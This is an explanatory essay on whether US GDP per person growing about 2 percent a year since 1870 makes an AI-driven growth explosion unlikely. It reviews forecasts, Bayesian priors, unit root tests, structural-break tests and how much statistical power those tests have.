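# What Long-Run GDP Statistics Can and Cannot Say About an AI-Driven Growth Explosion

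## The steady 2 percent trend and the argument built on it

Real gross domestic product (GDP) per person is the market value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation and divided by the population. In the United States it has grown at about 2 percent a year since 1870, with some sharp interruptions but no obvious lasting change of pace. Many economists and investors cite this record against predictions that artificial intelligence (AI) will raise growth to 10 or 30 percent a year. Their opponents reply that 150 years is a short and unusual stretch of economic history.

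### Growth rates and straight lines

An economy that grows at a constant rate adds a larger amount each year, so an ordinary graph of its output curves upward. Economists usually plot the natural logarithm of output per person (log output) instead. If output starts at Y₀ and grows at an annual rate g, after t years it equals Y₀(1 + g)^t, and its logarithm equals ln Y₀ + t × ln(1 + g). That is a straight line with a slope of ln(1 + g), which is 0.0198 a year for 2 percent growth. A gap of 0.1 from the line means that output is roughly 10 percent above or below the trend, whether in 1880 or 2020.

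Small differences in the slope matter a great deal once they compound.

| Growth per year | Output after 15 years (today = 1) | Output after 30 years | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.35 | 1.8 | 35 |
| 5% | 2.1 | 4.3 | 14 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 17 | 7 |
| 30% | 51 | about 2,600 | 2.6 |

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) recommend working through this arithmetic backwards, starting with how much richer people will be in 15 years and then calculating the growth rate that implies. Becoming twice as rich requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent. They add that growth will not jump overnight, so it must be faster in the later years. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, it must then be about 6 percent a year for the remaining ten to double output, or about 25 percent to raise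 it tenfold.

"Explosive growth" more or less standardly means growth of world output above 30 percent a year. That definition comes from Davidson (2021), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Other writers use a threshold of 10 or 15 percent, and some mean the United States rather than the world, so it helps to check which quantity a forecaster means.

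### The American record

BlackRock's *2026 Global Outlook* (2025) has a typical version of the chart. It runs from 1870 to 2024 on a log scale, uses historical data that the economists Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor compiled, and has a trend line of 1.9 percent a year. The difference between 1.9 and 2 percent is mostly rounding, but over 154 years an economy growing at 1.9 percent becomes about 18 times as rich, and one growing at 2 percent about 21 times.

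The period begins before homes had electric light or telephones and before anyone drove a car, and it ends with smartphones and language models. Output sometimes strayed from the trend line, but never far for long. Davidson considers the Great Depression of the 1930s the one real exception to the trend. The Reuters columnist Mike Dolan pointed to the big swings around the Second World War and two spells of above-trend growth, in the late nineteenth century and in the 1990s. Timothy Taylor of the blog Conversable Economist called the fit "quite remarkable" and asked anyone predicting a resurgence or collapse of growth to show some respect for it.

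The argument relies heavily on the United States because it has for most of this time been the leading frontier economy, meaning one that grows mainly from new technology rather than by catching up with richer countries. Poorer countries have had double-digit growth many times while adopting methods that already existed elsewhere, but those episodes are poor evidence about what an economy can do when it must first invent the methods. Davidson points out that the constancy is less striking for England and for Western Europe as a whole, which were also near the frontier, so the steady American trend may partly reflect the choice of country.

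### The argument in three steps

People state the sceptical argument in many ways, often in a single sentence. Set out in full, it goes like this:

1. Output per person in the United States has grown at a stable rate of about 2 percent a year since 1870.
2. No technology that arrived or spread in that time, including electricity, the car, the computer and the internet, moved the rate for long.
3. So, before considering any evidence specific to AI, one should think it very unlikely that AI will move the rate.

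BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, accepts the argument's premises but does not draw its conclusion. In a December 2025 report quoted in Dolan's column on Zawya, its strategists wrote that no major innovation of the past 150 years, from steam power to computing, had lifted the United States off its 2 percent path. They called such a breakout "a tall order" but thought it conceivable this time, because AI might speed up the process of invention itself. The firm held the same view in June 2026, when Boivin, Fishwick and colleagues (2026) wrote in *2026 Midyear Global Outlook* that neither electrification nor the internet had permanently lifted trend growth, and that an AI breakout was conceivable.

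Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who has studied long-run growth for decades, takes a similar position. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he accepts that growth has been stable near 2 percent for 150 years but still finds it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed it up. He expects "weak links", the tasks that machines still do badly, to slow the acceleration. Taylor, summarising the argument in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), concluded that total growth will change only modestly in the medium term, however fast AI capabilities improve. This conclusion leaves open the possibility of much faster growth later in the century, which the three-step argument, taken at full strength, rules out.

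Statisticians can test whether growth has been stable. The claim that no technology changed the growth rate is harder to test because it is about causes, and nobody has GDP data for an America without electricity. The conclusion also depends on an assumption that usually goes unstated, that AI is comparable to electricity and the computer. Someone could accept both premises and reject the conclusion because they think a machine that can do research differs in kind from one that can do sums, or because they think the industrial revolution is a better comparison for AI.

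### What a prior is

The conclusion is about a prior, the probability a person gives to an event before counting the evidence specific to it. A doctor who knows that one patient in a thousand has a disease starts from that figure and adjusts it for the test result. The sceptic proposes to start from the growth record in the same way and adjust for what people learn about AI.

Starting probabilities can matter more than the evidence that follows. If one person gives a growth explosion a probability of 2.5 percent and another gives it 25 percent, and both see evidence that is five times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it is not, Bayes' rule multiplies each person's odds by five. The first person's odds rise from 1:39 to 5:39, a probability of about 11 percent, and the second's rise from 1:3 to 5:3, a probability of over 60 percent. Neither has made a mistake, but the gap between them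 has grown from 22.5 percentage points to about 51.

Those two starting figures come from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) and 80 AI experts. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) recounts the result. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any single year before 2100. The median superforecaster first put the probability at 5 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 25 percent. The organisers had the participants share their reasoning and paid them for predicting the other group's answers. Afterwards the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent, while the AI experts' median had not changed. In a follow-up, 22 people with opposed views spent 20 to 80 hours each over two months learning to summarise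 the other side's arguments to its satisfaction, and their forecasts did not converge either.

According to the essay, people sensibly stay near their initial beliefs because the arguments on both sides are weak. This seems plausible, though the tournament cannot show that the growth record in particular makes superforecasters doubtful. It does show that much depends on whether the record justifies a low prior, and how low.

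### The opposing claim

Believers in an AI-driven acceleration mostly accept the American chart but object that it begins in 1870. *The Economist*, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *A bullish view of AI thats not so bullish*, reported that world output grew 0.1 percent a year over the seventeen centuries before 1700, 0.5 percent until 1820, 1.9 percent by the end of the nineteenth century and an average of 2.8 percent in the twentieth. At 0.1 percent, output takes almost 700 years to double. A person in 1700 who extrapolated from near-stagnation would have had a far longer record than the American chart's 150 years, and would have been wrong about what came next.

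In this debate, a growth regime is a long period in which average growth stays near one value or follows one rule. The believers claim that the years since 1870 make up a single regime. But steady growth within one regime is weak evidence of how often regimes end. Tamay Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch AI, made this point in *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk. He argued that farming societies probably grew much faster than hunter-gatherers, and industrial societies much faster than farming ones, so an acceleration of the disputed size is "something of a historical norm". Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argued that AI able to replace human labour broadly could plausibly speed growth up about tenfold, as the industrial revolution had done. They considered nine counterarguments and found none decisive.

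Davidson compares the world and American growth records. World growth first passed 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took thousands of years and the second about five hundred, so a naive extrapolation puts the next one, to 30 percent, within a few decades. An equally naive extrapolation of the American series gives 2 percent growth until 2100.

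The two series can both be right, because they measure different things. World output includes population growth and the catching-up of poorer countries, while the American series measures output per person in a country at the technological frontier. The ancient figures are also far rougher. Davidson gives the steady modern trend more weight for the near future, since its data are newer and better, and the long acceleration more weight over longer horizons. On the two trends alone, Davidson would neither rule out explosive growth by 2100 nor expect it. That is a reasonable reading, but a much weaker claim than the one some AI developers make about the 2030s.

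### How far apart the forecasts are

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the coming decade. Moll and Imas quote both and answer that growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years is extremely unlikely. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, and have bet money that US output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk 2026) collects published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade. The forecasts range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points.

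Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they have doubts about how those capabilities turn into GDP. They can't rely heavily on the American trend either, because their own figure of 4.7 percent growth for 15 years would leave output per person almost 50 percent above the 2 percent line. If the three-step argument counts strongly against Amodei's figure, it also counts against theirs.

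Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reports a survey with the same gap between capability and growth, in which economists and AI experts expected major AI progress but growth much like today's. Asked to suppose extremely rapid progress by 2030, they put growth by 2050 at 3.5 percent a year, compared with 2.4 percent in 2025. These figures are for total GDP, which grows a little faster than GDP per person because the population is also growing. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) worked out a wider range of scenarios for Anthropic's institute in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In the most extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15 percent a year. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so the 15 percent figure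 follows from a set of assumptions and is not a forecast.

### Three questions in one

"Is the trend stable?" can mean at least three things, and people on both sides slide between them.

- Do shocks to the level of output last? Suppose a depression leaves output 10 percent below the line. The economy might grow faster than 2 percent for some years until it is back on the old line, or it might resume growing at 2 percent from the lower level and stay 10 percent poorer than it would have been. Average growth over the following century is close to 2 percent either way.
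- Has the average growth rate changed? This concerns the slope of the line. Economists look for dates at which the slope shifted and ask whether the shift is larger than chance would produce, and Jones is among those who have run such tests on the American series.
- Could the growth rate change in future? An economy that grows at 2 percent until 2030 and at 10 percent afterwards has exactly the same record up to 2030 as one that never changes.

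The answers to these questions are largely independent. Shocks can have permanent effects in an economy whose average growth rate never changes, and an economy can keep returning to its trend line for 150 years and then leave it. When BlackRock's strategists write that the 2 percent trend has held, they are describing the past slope. Investors want to know the future slope, which they can't judge from the trend line without evidence from earlier changes in the growth regime or an explanation of what has kept growth steady and whether AI would change that.

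## What unit root tests ask, and what their answers imply for growth

Economists have argued since the early 1980s over whether an economy returns to its trend line after a shock. One side holds that American output always does, apart from one or two exceptional dates. This is much weaker support for the 2 percent argument than it sounds, as the equations show.

### A fixed trend or a random walk

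Let y_t stand for log output in year t. In the fixed-trend model, output is a straight line plus a gap that fades:

y_t = a + bt + c_t, where c_t = ρc_{t−1} + ε_t and ρ lies between 0 and 1

Here a is the starting level, b is growth per year, and c_t is the gap between actual output and the line. Each year's gap is a share ρ of last year's gap plus a new random shock ε_t. If ρ is 0.8, a depression that leaves output 10 percent below the line leaves it 8 percent below a year later, about 3 percent below after five years and 1 percent below after ten. Statisticians call this kind of series trend-stationary because the gaps keep the same average and spread over time.

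The alternative is a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_{t−1} + g + ε_t

Each year, output starts from the previous year's level, grows by an average of g (the drift), and is hit by a shock. Output does not return to its old path after a shock, so the loss from a depression is permanent. Such a series has a "unit root", meaning that the coefficient on last year's output is exactly 1. In practice, both models also include short-run dynamics, because a bad year often follows another bad year.

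*Unit Roots in Real GNP* (Christiano and Eichenbaum, 1989) reduces the difference between a fixed trend and a unit root to how much unexpectedly high output this year should change the best forecast for the infinitely distant future. The forecast should change under a unit root but not under a fixed trend. The models have no other testable difference, and nobody has observations on the infinitely distant future. The paper's full abstract, "No, and maybe not," answers its subtitle, which asks whether economists know which model is right and whether they care.

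### The Dickey-Fuller regression

The standard test comes from the statisticians David Dickey and Wayne Fuller, who developed it in the 1970s. It estimates one equation that contains both models:

y_t = ρy_{t−1} + α + βt + φ₁Δy_{t−1} + … + φ_kΔy_{t−k} + ε_t

- ρy_{t−1} carries last year's output into this year. The test is about the size of ρ.
- α is a constant and βt is a straight-line time trend.
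- Δy_{t−1}, Δy_{t−2} and so on are the growth rates of the previous k years, with weights φ. They absorb the short-run momentum of booms and recessions, and they are the reason for the word "augmented" in the test's full name.
- ε_t is what remains, which the test assumes to be independent shocks of constant spread.

Substituting the fixed-trend model into this equation gives α = a(1 − ρ) + ρb and β = b(1 − ρ). If ρ = 1, then β = 0 and α = b, so the time trend drops out and the series is a random walk with drift b. The null hypothesis is ρ = 1, and the test rejects it in favor of the alternative, ρ < 1, only when the data provide strong evidence against it.

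The test statistic is the estimate of ρ minus 1, all divided by the estimate's standard error. Even when a unit root is present, the estimate tends to fall below 1, so a test using ordinary statistical tables would reject the unit root far too often. Dickey and Fuller worked out special tables for this test. Papell and Prodan, in *The Uncertain Unit Root in U.S. Real GDP*, calculated that with 129 years of data the statistic must fall below −3.60 to reject a unit root at the 5 percent level, compared with the usual one-sided threshold of about −1.65.

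This makes a unit root hard to reject, and the test often has low power, meaning a low probability of detecting a fixed trend that is really there. If ρ is 0.9, gaps close so slowly that a few decades of fixed-trend data look much like a random walk. A failure to reject is therefore weak evidence for a unit root. The researcher must also choose k, the number of past growth rates to include. Some start with none and add them until the next one is insignificant, while others start with eight or so and delete them. The choice of k affects the results a good deal.

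### Does 1929 count?

Until 1982 economists routinely drew a line through log output and called the deviations the business cycle. Nelson and Plosser (1982), in *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*, tested 14 long annual American series and could not reject a unit root in 13 of them, including real gross national product (GNP, a close relative of GDP) for 1909 to 1970. They inferred that most movements in output are permanent, and that the shocks behind them are mainly real ones, such as changes in technology, because the effects of monetary policy presumably wear off.

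In *Are Output Fluctuations Transitory?*, Campbell and Mankiw used postwar quarterly data to estimate that a 1 percent surprise in GNP should move the long-run forecast by more than 1 percent. Christiano and Eichenbaum found that this result depended on the statistical specification. With the one Campbell and Mankiw emphasised, which uses two lags each of growth and shocks, a unit root looked plausible. With three lags of each, the same data favoured a fixed trend. Neither economic theory nor the data gave a convincing reason to prefer one specification.

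Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that a single break in the trend can distort the test's result. Suppose output follows a fixed trend line that drops once, in 1929, and then continues at its old slope. Fitting one unbroken line through the whole series would leave output above it for decades and then below it for decades. Gaps that last that long look like permanent shocks, so the test fails to reject a unit root. Perron proved that this problem remains even with unlimited data.

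Perron's remedy was to add two variables to the regression. A step variable, equal to 0 through 1929 and 1 in every later year, captures a drop in the trend line. An impulse variable, equal to 1 only in 1930, captures the drop if the series is a random walk, because a single shock to a random walk is permanent. After allowing for the 1929 break, Perron rejected the unit root in 11 of Nelson and Plosser's 14 series. He also rejected it in post-war quarterly GNP after allowing the trend's slope to fall in 1973, the year of the oil price shock. On this reading, only two shocks in the century had lasting effects.

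Perron stated that this conclusion depends on treating 1929 and 1973 as events from outside the process that generates ordinary fluctuations, and so taking them out of the model by hand.

Zivot and Andrews (1990), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, objected to how Perron picked the break dates. A researcher who has seen the graph already knows where the big drop is, and choosing that year makes it more likely that the test will reject a unit root. Their version tries every possible break year, keeps the one that gives the strongest evidence against a unit root, and sets a stricter threshold to allow for the search. The evidence against a unit root then weakened for many of the series but became stronger for real GNP, where the selected year was also 1929. For the post-war quarterly data, the selected year was 1972, and the test did not reject a unit root.

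### Longer records favour a fixed trend

In the 1990s several economists extended the data back to about 1870. A test keeps its null hypothesis unless the evidence against it is strong, so *Further Investigation of the Uncertain Unit Root in GNP* (Cheung and Chinn, 1994) uses two tests with opposite nulls. One is a more powerful version of the Dickey-Fuller test, whose null is a unit root, and the other takes a fixed trend as its null. If only one test rejects its null, the data favour the other test's null. If neither does, the data don't distinguish between the two.

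For GNP per person from 1869 to 1986, the tests rejected the unit root at the 1 percent level and could not reject the fixed trend. Simulations put the power of the two tests at 90 and 79 percent, so both were likely to reject a false hypothesis. The results were inconclusive for quarterly data from 1948 to 1993 and for Nelson and Plosser's sample of 1909 to 1970. The quarterly series has more observations than the annual one but covers 45 years instead of 118. A longer period helps more than frequent observations because it takes many decades to see whether output returns to its trend.

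Diebold and Senhadji (1996), in *Deterministic vs. Stochastic Trend in U.S. GNP, Yet Again*, also found that long samples reject the unit root. They called repeating the "we don't know, and we don't care" mantra scientifically irresponsible, a criticism fairly clearly aimed at Christiano and Eichenbaum. They were equally critical of the blanket view that all such series have fixed trends.

Results for other countries are more mixed. Cheung (1994), in *Aggregate output dynamics in the twentieth century*, tested output per person in the G7 countries from 1900 to 1990. The standard test could not reject a unit root in any of them, but tests that allowed the trend to change level or slope found much less evidence for one. Cheung placed these changes after the Depression in the United States, Britain and Canada, and after the Second World War in France, Germany, Italy and Japan.

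The American result is also open to question. *Further Evidence on the Uncertain (Fractional) Unit Root in Real GNP* tests Diebold and Senhadji's data with the fixed trend, instead of the unit root, as the null hypothesis, and easily rejects the fixed trend too. Perhaps neither model describes the series, which would not be surprising given how simple both are.

### Simulated economies with a bad 1930

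The most damaging reply to the fixed-trend results is Nelson and Murray's *The Uncertain Trend in U.S. GDP* (1997). They first reproduced the evidence they were disputing, finding that the Dickey-Fuller, Perron and Zivot-Andrews tests all rejected a unit root in real GDP from 1870 to 1994, most of them strongly.

Their main complaint was that all three tests assume that the same process, with shocks of the same size, generated the whole series. Annual growth had a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points from 1870 to 1929, 11.8 points from 1930 to 1946 and 2.6 points from 1947 to 1994. Each period looked consistent within itself, but they looked very different from one another. The figures before 1929 are also reconstructions. Historians of the national accounts drew trends between benchmark years and filled in the ups and downs from indicators such as commodity output. A series that someone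 has built as deviations from a trend will tend to look like deviations from a trend. (This affects the wiggles more than the average slope, so it doesn't undermine the 2 percent figure itself.)

To find out how much this matters, Nelson and Murray simulated economies that had a unit root by construction. Growth each year equalled 0.027, plus 0.17 times the previous year's growth, plus a random shock with a standard deviation of 0.025, with all three values fitted to post-war data. They summed the growth rates to get levels, producing 1,000 histories of 62 years, the length of Nelson and Plosser's sample, and 1,000 of 125 years, the length of the full sample.

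Then they lowered log output in 1930 alone by fixed amounts ranging from 0.1 to 0.4. The largest dip is a loss of about a third of output. In 1931 each artificial economy was back on the path it would have followed without the dip. Every rejection of the unit root in these data is an error, which a test at the 5 percent level should make 5 percent of the time. The table gives the actual error rates, in percent, when the researcher chooses the number of lags by starting from zero.

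| Dip in 1930 | Dickey-Fuller, 62 years | Perron, 62 years | Zivot-Andrews, 62 years | Dickey-Fuller, 125 years | Perron, 125 years | Zivot-Andrews, 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 19 | 7 | 5 | 11 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 27 | 48 | 37 | 13 | 31 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 61 | 73 | 17 | 39 | 33 |
| 0.4 | 64 | 74 | 91 | 21 | 50 | 34 |

A single bad year can make the tests find a fixed trend that does not exist, because a sharp fall followed by an immediate recovery looks like strong reversion to a line, and one large episode can dominate the estimate of ρ. Error rates fall in longer samples, where the episode has less weight. Lag selection also causes some errors on its own. When the researcher starts with eight lags and deletes them, the Dickey-Fuller and Perron tests err about 10 percent of the time in the short samples with no dip, and the Zivot-Andrews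 test errs 16 percent of the time.

The variables that mark a break were even less reliable. In simulated histories with no break, the step variable looked significant at the 5 percent level in about 20 percent of the Perron regressions and more than 90 percent of the Zivot-Andrews ones. Searching for a break year will almost always turn up a year that looks like a break. A step in 1929 that is "highly significant" by the usual t-statistic is therefore almost no evidence about whether the Depression permanently lowered output.

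A one-year dip only roughly represents the Depression and the war, so Nelson and Murray tried other patterns. A loss of 0.2 that lasted from 1930 to 1939 caused few false rejections by the Dickey-Fuller test. When they added the actual ups and downs of 1930 to 1945 to each 125-year history, that test wrongly rejected the unit root 68 percent of the time when lags were added starting from zero, and 50 percent of the time when lags were deleted starting from eight. A different test, by Peter Phillips and Perron, wrongly rejected it only 8 percent of the time on the same histories. The problem therefore affects the tests that had produced the fixed-trend consensus, but not all unit root tests.

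### A slump in 1994 that nobody noticed

Nelson and Murray then tested only the years from 1946 to 1994, when the data are good and the shocks are similar in size. With one lag, the Dickey-Fuller statistic was −2.18, the median value under a true unit root. This does not establish a unit root, because by one of their calculations the same data were also compatible with a fixed trend and a ρ as low as 0.72.

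They used an economic argument to choose between the two. If output follows a fixed trend, the gap between output and the trend line should be the business cycle. But a line through the post-war data puts the economy below trend for most of the years to 1963, above it for the next 20 years, and about 8 percent below it in 1994. A line with a break in 1929 puts the 1994 shortfall at 14 percent. Employment and the use of factory capacity give nearly the opposite picture, with a strong economy in the 1960s, a weak one in the 1970s, and near full employment in 1994, when the Federal Reserve was worried about inflation.

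This is a good argument against treating every deviation from the line as a temporary slump. It is weaker against the chart of output per person, because Nelson and Murray used total GDP. American population growth slowed over the period, and a straight line through total output will overshoot for that reason alone. A defender of the fixed trend could also say that productivity moves in slow swings around the line that are unrelated to unemployment, but would then be giving up the original idea that the deviations are business cycles.

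Papell and Prodan responded to the simulations with tests that let the trend shift twice, and the search for dates picked 1929 and 1940. One version also required the second shift to cancel the first, so that the economy returns to its old trend line. Both versions rejected the unit root in GDP from 1870 to 1998, with p-values that rounded to zero. Papell and Prodan then simulated unit-root economies with large temporary swings between 1930 and 1945, and counted how often these gave results as extreme as the real data. This happened 9.4 percent of the time with the ordinary Dickey-Fuller test, 5.4 percent with two unrestricted shifts and 5.0 percent with two that cancel.

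They concluded that the objection does not affect the tests with two breaks. That seems a little generous, because the simulation turned a near-certain rejection into a borderline one at the usual 5 percent threshold, using a model whose two shifts fit the known events of the 1930s and 1940s. The long American record probably does contain some pull towards a trend line, but the strength of the evidence depends heavily on how one treats 16 years.

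### Recent work on persistence

Instead of choosing between the two models, newer studies often estimate a number, d, that measures how long shocks last. A fixed trend with quickly fading gaps has d = 0, and a random walk has d = 1. If d is between 0 and 1, shocks fade slowly. If d is above 1, their effect on the level of GDP keeps growing. Caporale and Gil-Alana (2025), in *Persistence in Real GDP*, estimated d for 17 European countries and the United States from 1960 to 2023. Their estimates ranged from 1.16 for Sweden and Ireland to 1.38 for Greece and the United States, and they concluded that shocks permanently affect output in all 18 countries.

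This evidence looks weak, at least for the United States. The fitted US trend rises by about 5.2 percent a year, much faster than real output grew. It also starts at about $3,000, roughly US GDP per person in 1960 in 1960 dollars. The series therefore seems to include inflation, which is persistent and would push d upwards. The later *Persistence in Real GDP Growth Rates* (Caporale, Gil-Alana and Perez Tellechea, 2026) found that shocks to growth fade quickly in the United States and Britain but not in Japan. The US and British results fit an ordinary unit root in the level of output.

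### Both models hold average growth constant

The fixed-trend model and the random walk differ in what happens to the level of output after a shock, but both assume that average growth (b in the first, g in the second) is the same in every year, past and future. A test that chooses between the two models can't check this assumption.

Unit root tests do not reliably detect even a past change in growth. Perron showed that a series with a fixed trend whose slope changes once can be mistaken for one with a unit root, so a failure to reject the unit root is compatible with a change in growth. Conversely, Nelson and Murray pointed out that a gradual but large enough slowdown leads the test to reject the unit root even though the series has no fixed trend. Separate tests examine the growth rate itself.

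Unit root tests don't usually allow for accelerating growth either, because they test ρ = 1 against a ρ below 1. A ρ above 1 would make gaps from the trend line grow by themselves. Nelson and Murray excluded such values in advance when they calculated which ρ the post-war data allow. That is normal practice and sensible for studying recessions, but it means their result is not evidence against self-reinforcing growth.

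The unit root dispute matters little for an explosion. If yearly shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of 2.4 percent, close to the post-war American figure, their combined standard deviation in a random walk grows with the square root of time. After 25 years it is 2.4 × √25 = 12 percent of output. Spread over the 25 years, that is 12 / 25 = 0.48, or about half a percentage point of average growth a year. With a fixed trend, ρ = 0.8 and the same shocks, the standard deviation of the gap from the trend line never exceeds 2.4 / √(1 − 0.8²) = 4 percent.

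| Years ahead | Level, random walk | Level, fixed trend | Average yearly growth, random walk | Average yearly growth, fixed trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±7.6% | ±4.0% | ±0.76 points | ±0.40 points |
| 25 | ±12% | ±4.0% | ±0.48 points | ±0.16 points |
| 50 | ±17% | ±4.0% | ±0.34 points | ±0.08 points |

The ranges are one standard deviation either way, for an economy that starts on its trend. The difference between 4 and 12 percent of GDP matters to someone planning a pension system, but over 25 years the entire dispute amounts to about a third of a percentage point of growth a year. The gap between 2 percent and 10 percent growth is 8 points. After 25 years, output is 1.6 times its starting level at 2 percent growth and 10.8 times at 10 percent.

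Under the random walk, the 10 percent path lies almost 16 standard deviations above the expected one. Even with the full 1870–1994 spread of 5.6 points, which includes the Depression and the war, it lies nearly 7 standard deviations above. Either figure makes the probability of an explosion negligible if g stays at 2 percent forever. The calculation covers only the chance of 25 years of good luck around an unchanged average, whereas people expect AI to change the average.

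The choice of g is also less certain than the formulas suggest. *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series* plots post-war American GNP per person with two straight-line forecasts, one fitted to the 1950s and the other to the 1960s, and the 1960s line rises visibly faster. If forecasters let g drift from year to year, their forecast intervals become much wider.

Perron's defence of the fixed trend is also hard to use against AI forecasts. Perron treats the two largest departures from the trend, in 1929 and 1973, as outside events that the model does not explain or predict. An AI-driven acceleration would be another such event. Nelson and Murray objected that marking breaks after the fact gives "no guidance as to the likelihood or size of future shocks", and a sceptic needs an estimate of that likelihood to form a prior.

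## Tests for changes in the growth rate since 1870

A straight line drawn through the log of American output per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended to 1987 overestimates output per person in 1987 by about 5 percent. Jones (1995) presented this exercise, an idea from David Weil and Lawrence Summers, in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*. It is probably the most persuasive single piece of evidence that the American growth rate has not changed. An error of 5 percent after 58 years amounts to less than 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. Output per person grew by 1.81 percent a year from 1880 to 1929 and by 1.75 percent from 1929 to 1987, a slight slowdown that runs against the view that electricity, cars and computers sped growth up.

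Some of the forecast's accuracy may be luck. If output followed a random walk with shocks as small as the post-war ones, the standard error of a 58-year forecast like this one would be more than a quarter of GDP, and an error of 5 percent or less would occur only about one time in seven. An error that small is much less surprising if output returns to a fixed trend line after shocks.

### Jones's four tests

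Jones also tested the annual growth rates from 1880 to 1987 in four ways.

| Test | Estimate | Test statistic | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time trend in growth | +0.0013 points a year | 0.10 | about 2 |
| Dickey-Fuller test on growth rates | 0.246 of a deviation carries over to the next year | −7.98 | −3.51 |
| One break at an unknown date | +1.63 points, in 1933 | 2.14 | 6.17 |
| Average for 1950–1987 minus average for 1880–1929 | +0.096 points | 0.11 | about 2 |

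The first test fits a line through the growth rates, and the line is almost flat. Jones applied the Dickey-Fuller test, which usually examines the level of output, to growth. A unit root in growth would mean that one good decade permanently raises expected growth, and the test easily rejects this. About a quarter of the deviation in an unusually good or bad year carries over into the next year, and very little lasts beyond that. The comparison of averages, which leaves out the Depression and the Second World War, shows a difference of a tenth of a percentage point.

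A test can reject a unit root in growth even if the underlying growth rate drifts slowly. If that rate moved up or down at random by 0.1 percentage points each year, it would typically end up one point away from where it started after a century. Yearly noise of several points would hide most of that movement.

Jones concluded that either nothing since 1880 has had a large and lasting effect on American growth, or the effects have "miraculously been offsetting". Jones was arguing against theories in which more investment or research permanently raises the growth rate, since the number of scientists and engineers had risen exponentially while growth stayed the same. The second possibility matters as much as the first for the AI debate. If electricity raised growth while an older source of growth was fading, total growth would look constant, and it would be wrong to claim that no technology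 had ever changed the growth rate.

### How to look for a break without knowing its date

Testing for a break is simple if the researcher knows the date in advance, for example because a law took effect that year. The researcher compares average growth before and after the date, divides the difference by its standard error and squares the result to get a Wald statistic. If average growth never changed, this statistic exceeds 3.84 in about 5 percent of samples and 2.07 in about 15 percent.

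Nobody knows in advance when a growth regime would have changed, so the researcher has to search:

1. Set aside the first and last 15 percent of the years, because an average over a handful of years is too noisy to compare with anything. Jones's candidate dates ran from 1896 to 1970.
2. Split the sample at each remaining year in turn and calculate the Wald statistic for that split.
3. Keep the largest statistic and the year that produced it.
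4. Compare it with the largest statistic that the same search would turn up in a series with no break.

The last step requires a higher threshold because the search covers 75 splits, any of which could pass by chance. If the splits were independent, at least one would pass 3.84 in 98 percent of series without a break. Neighbouring splits share nearly all their data, so the real figure is lower, but still far above 5 percent. For a fairly lenient test at the 15 percent level, Jones's threshold was 6.17, compared with 2.07 for a date known in advance.

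The largest statistic, for a break in 1933, was only 2.14, so the search found no break. The estimated change was still large. Growth averaged about 1 percent a year before 1933 and about 2.6 percent after, a difference of 1.63 points with an implied standard error of about 1.1 points. But 1933 was the bottom of the Depression, so this split puts the crash on one side and the recovery and the war boom on the other.

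Tests for a single break in the growth rate can also miss a change that is later reversed. Sobreira, Nunes and Rodrigues (2013), in *Characterizing economic growth paths based on new structural change tests*, warned that these tests have low power in such cases because average growth looks similar on either side of any single date. For Austria, Germany and Brazil, their test found no evidence of a break when the alternative was one break, but clear evidence when it was two. They cautioned against treating a failure to find a break as evidence that none occurred. A technology that raised growth for 30 years and then ran out would produce this pattern of a break followed by a reversal.

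### How large a change the data could have missed

Jones acknowledged that these results are imprecise. Growth averaged 1.81 percent in the first period and 1.91 percent in the second. The difference is 0.096 percentage points with a standard error of 0.893, so the 95 percent interval for the change in the underlying growth rate runs from −1.69 to +1.88. Good or bad luck can make measured growth differ from the underlying rate. At the upper end of the interval, the underlying rate doubled after 1929 but a run of bad years hid the increase. At the lower end, it fell almost to zero. The time trend is no more precise. Its interval of −0.25 to +0.28 points per decade allows a rise of 3 points over the whole period.

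The power of the test can be calculated from the same standard error. A measured difference is significant at the 5 percent level if it exceeds 1.96 × 0.893 = 1.75 points. If the true change is δ, the measured change is distributed around δ with a standard deviation of 0.893, so the chance of detecting an increase is approximately Φ(δ/0.893 − 1.96), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

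| True rise in average growth | Chance that the test detects it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 8% |
| 1 point | 20% |
| 1.5 points | 39% |
| 2 points | 61% |
| 2.5 points | 80% |
| 3 points | 92% |

A permanent rise of one percentage point in the growth rate would leave a country about three-quarters richer after 58 years than it would otherwise have been, yet this test would miss it four times out of five. The data therefore only partly support the claim that no technology has changed the growth rate. They support it for changes of 3 points, but provide much less evidence about whether electricity or the car changed the rate by half a point or a point.

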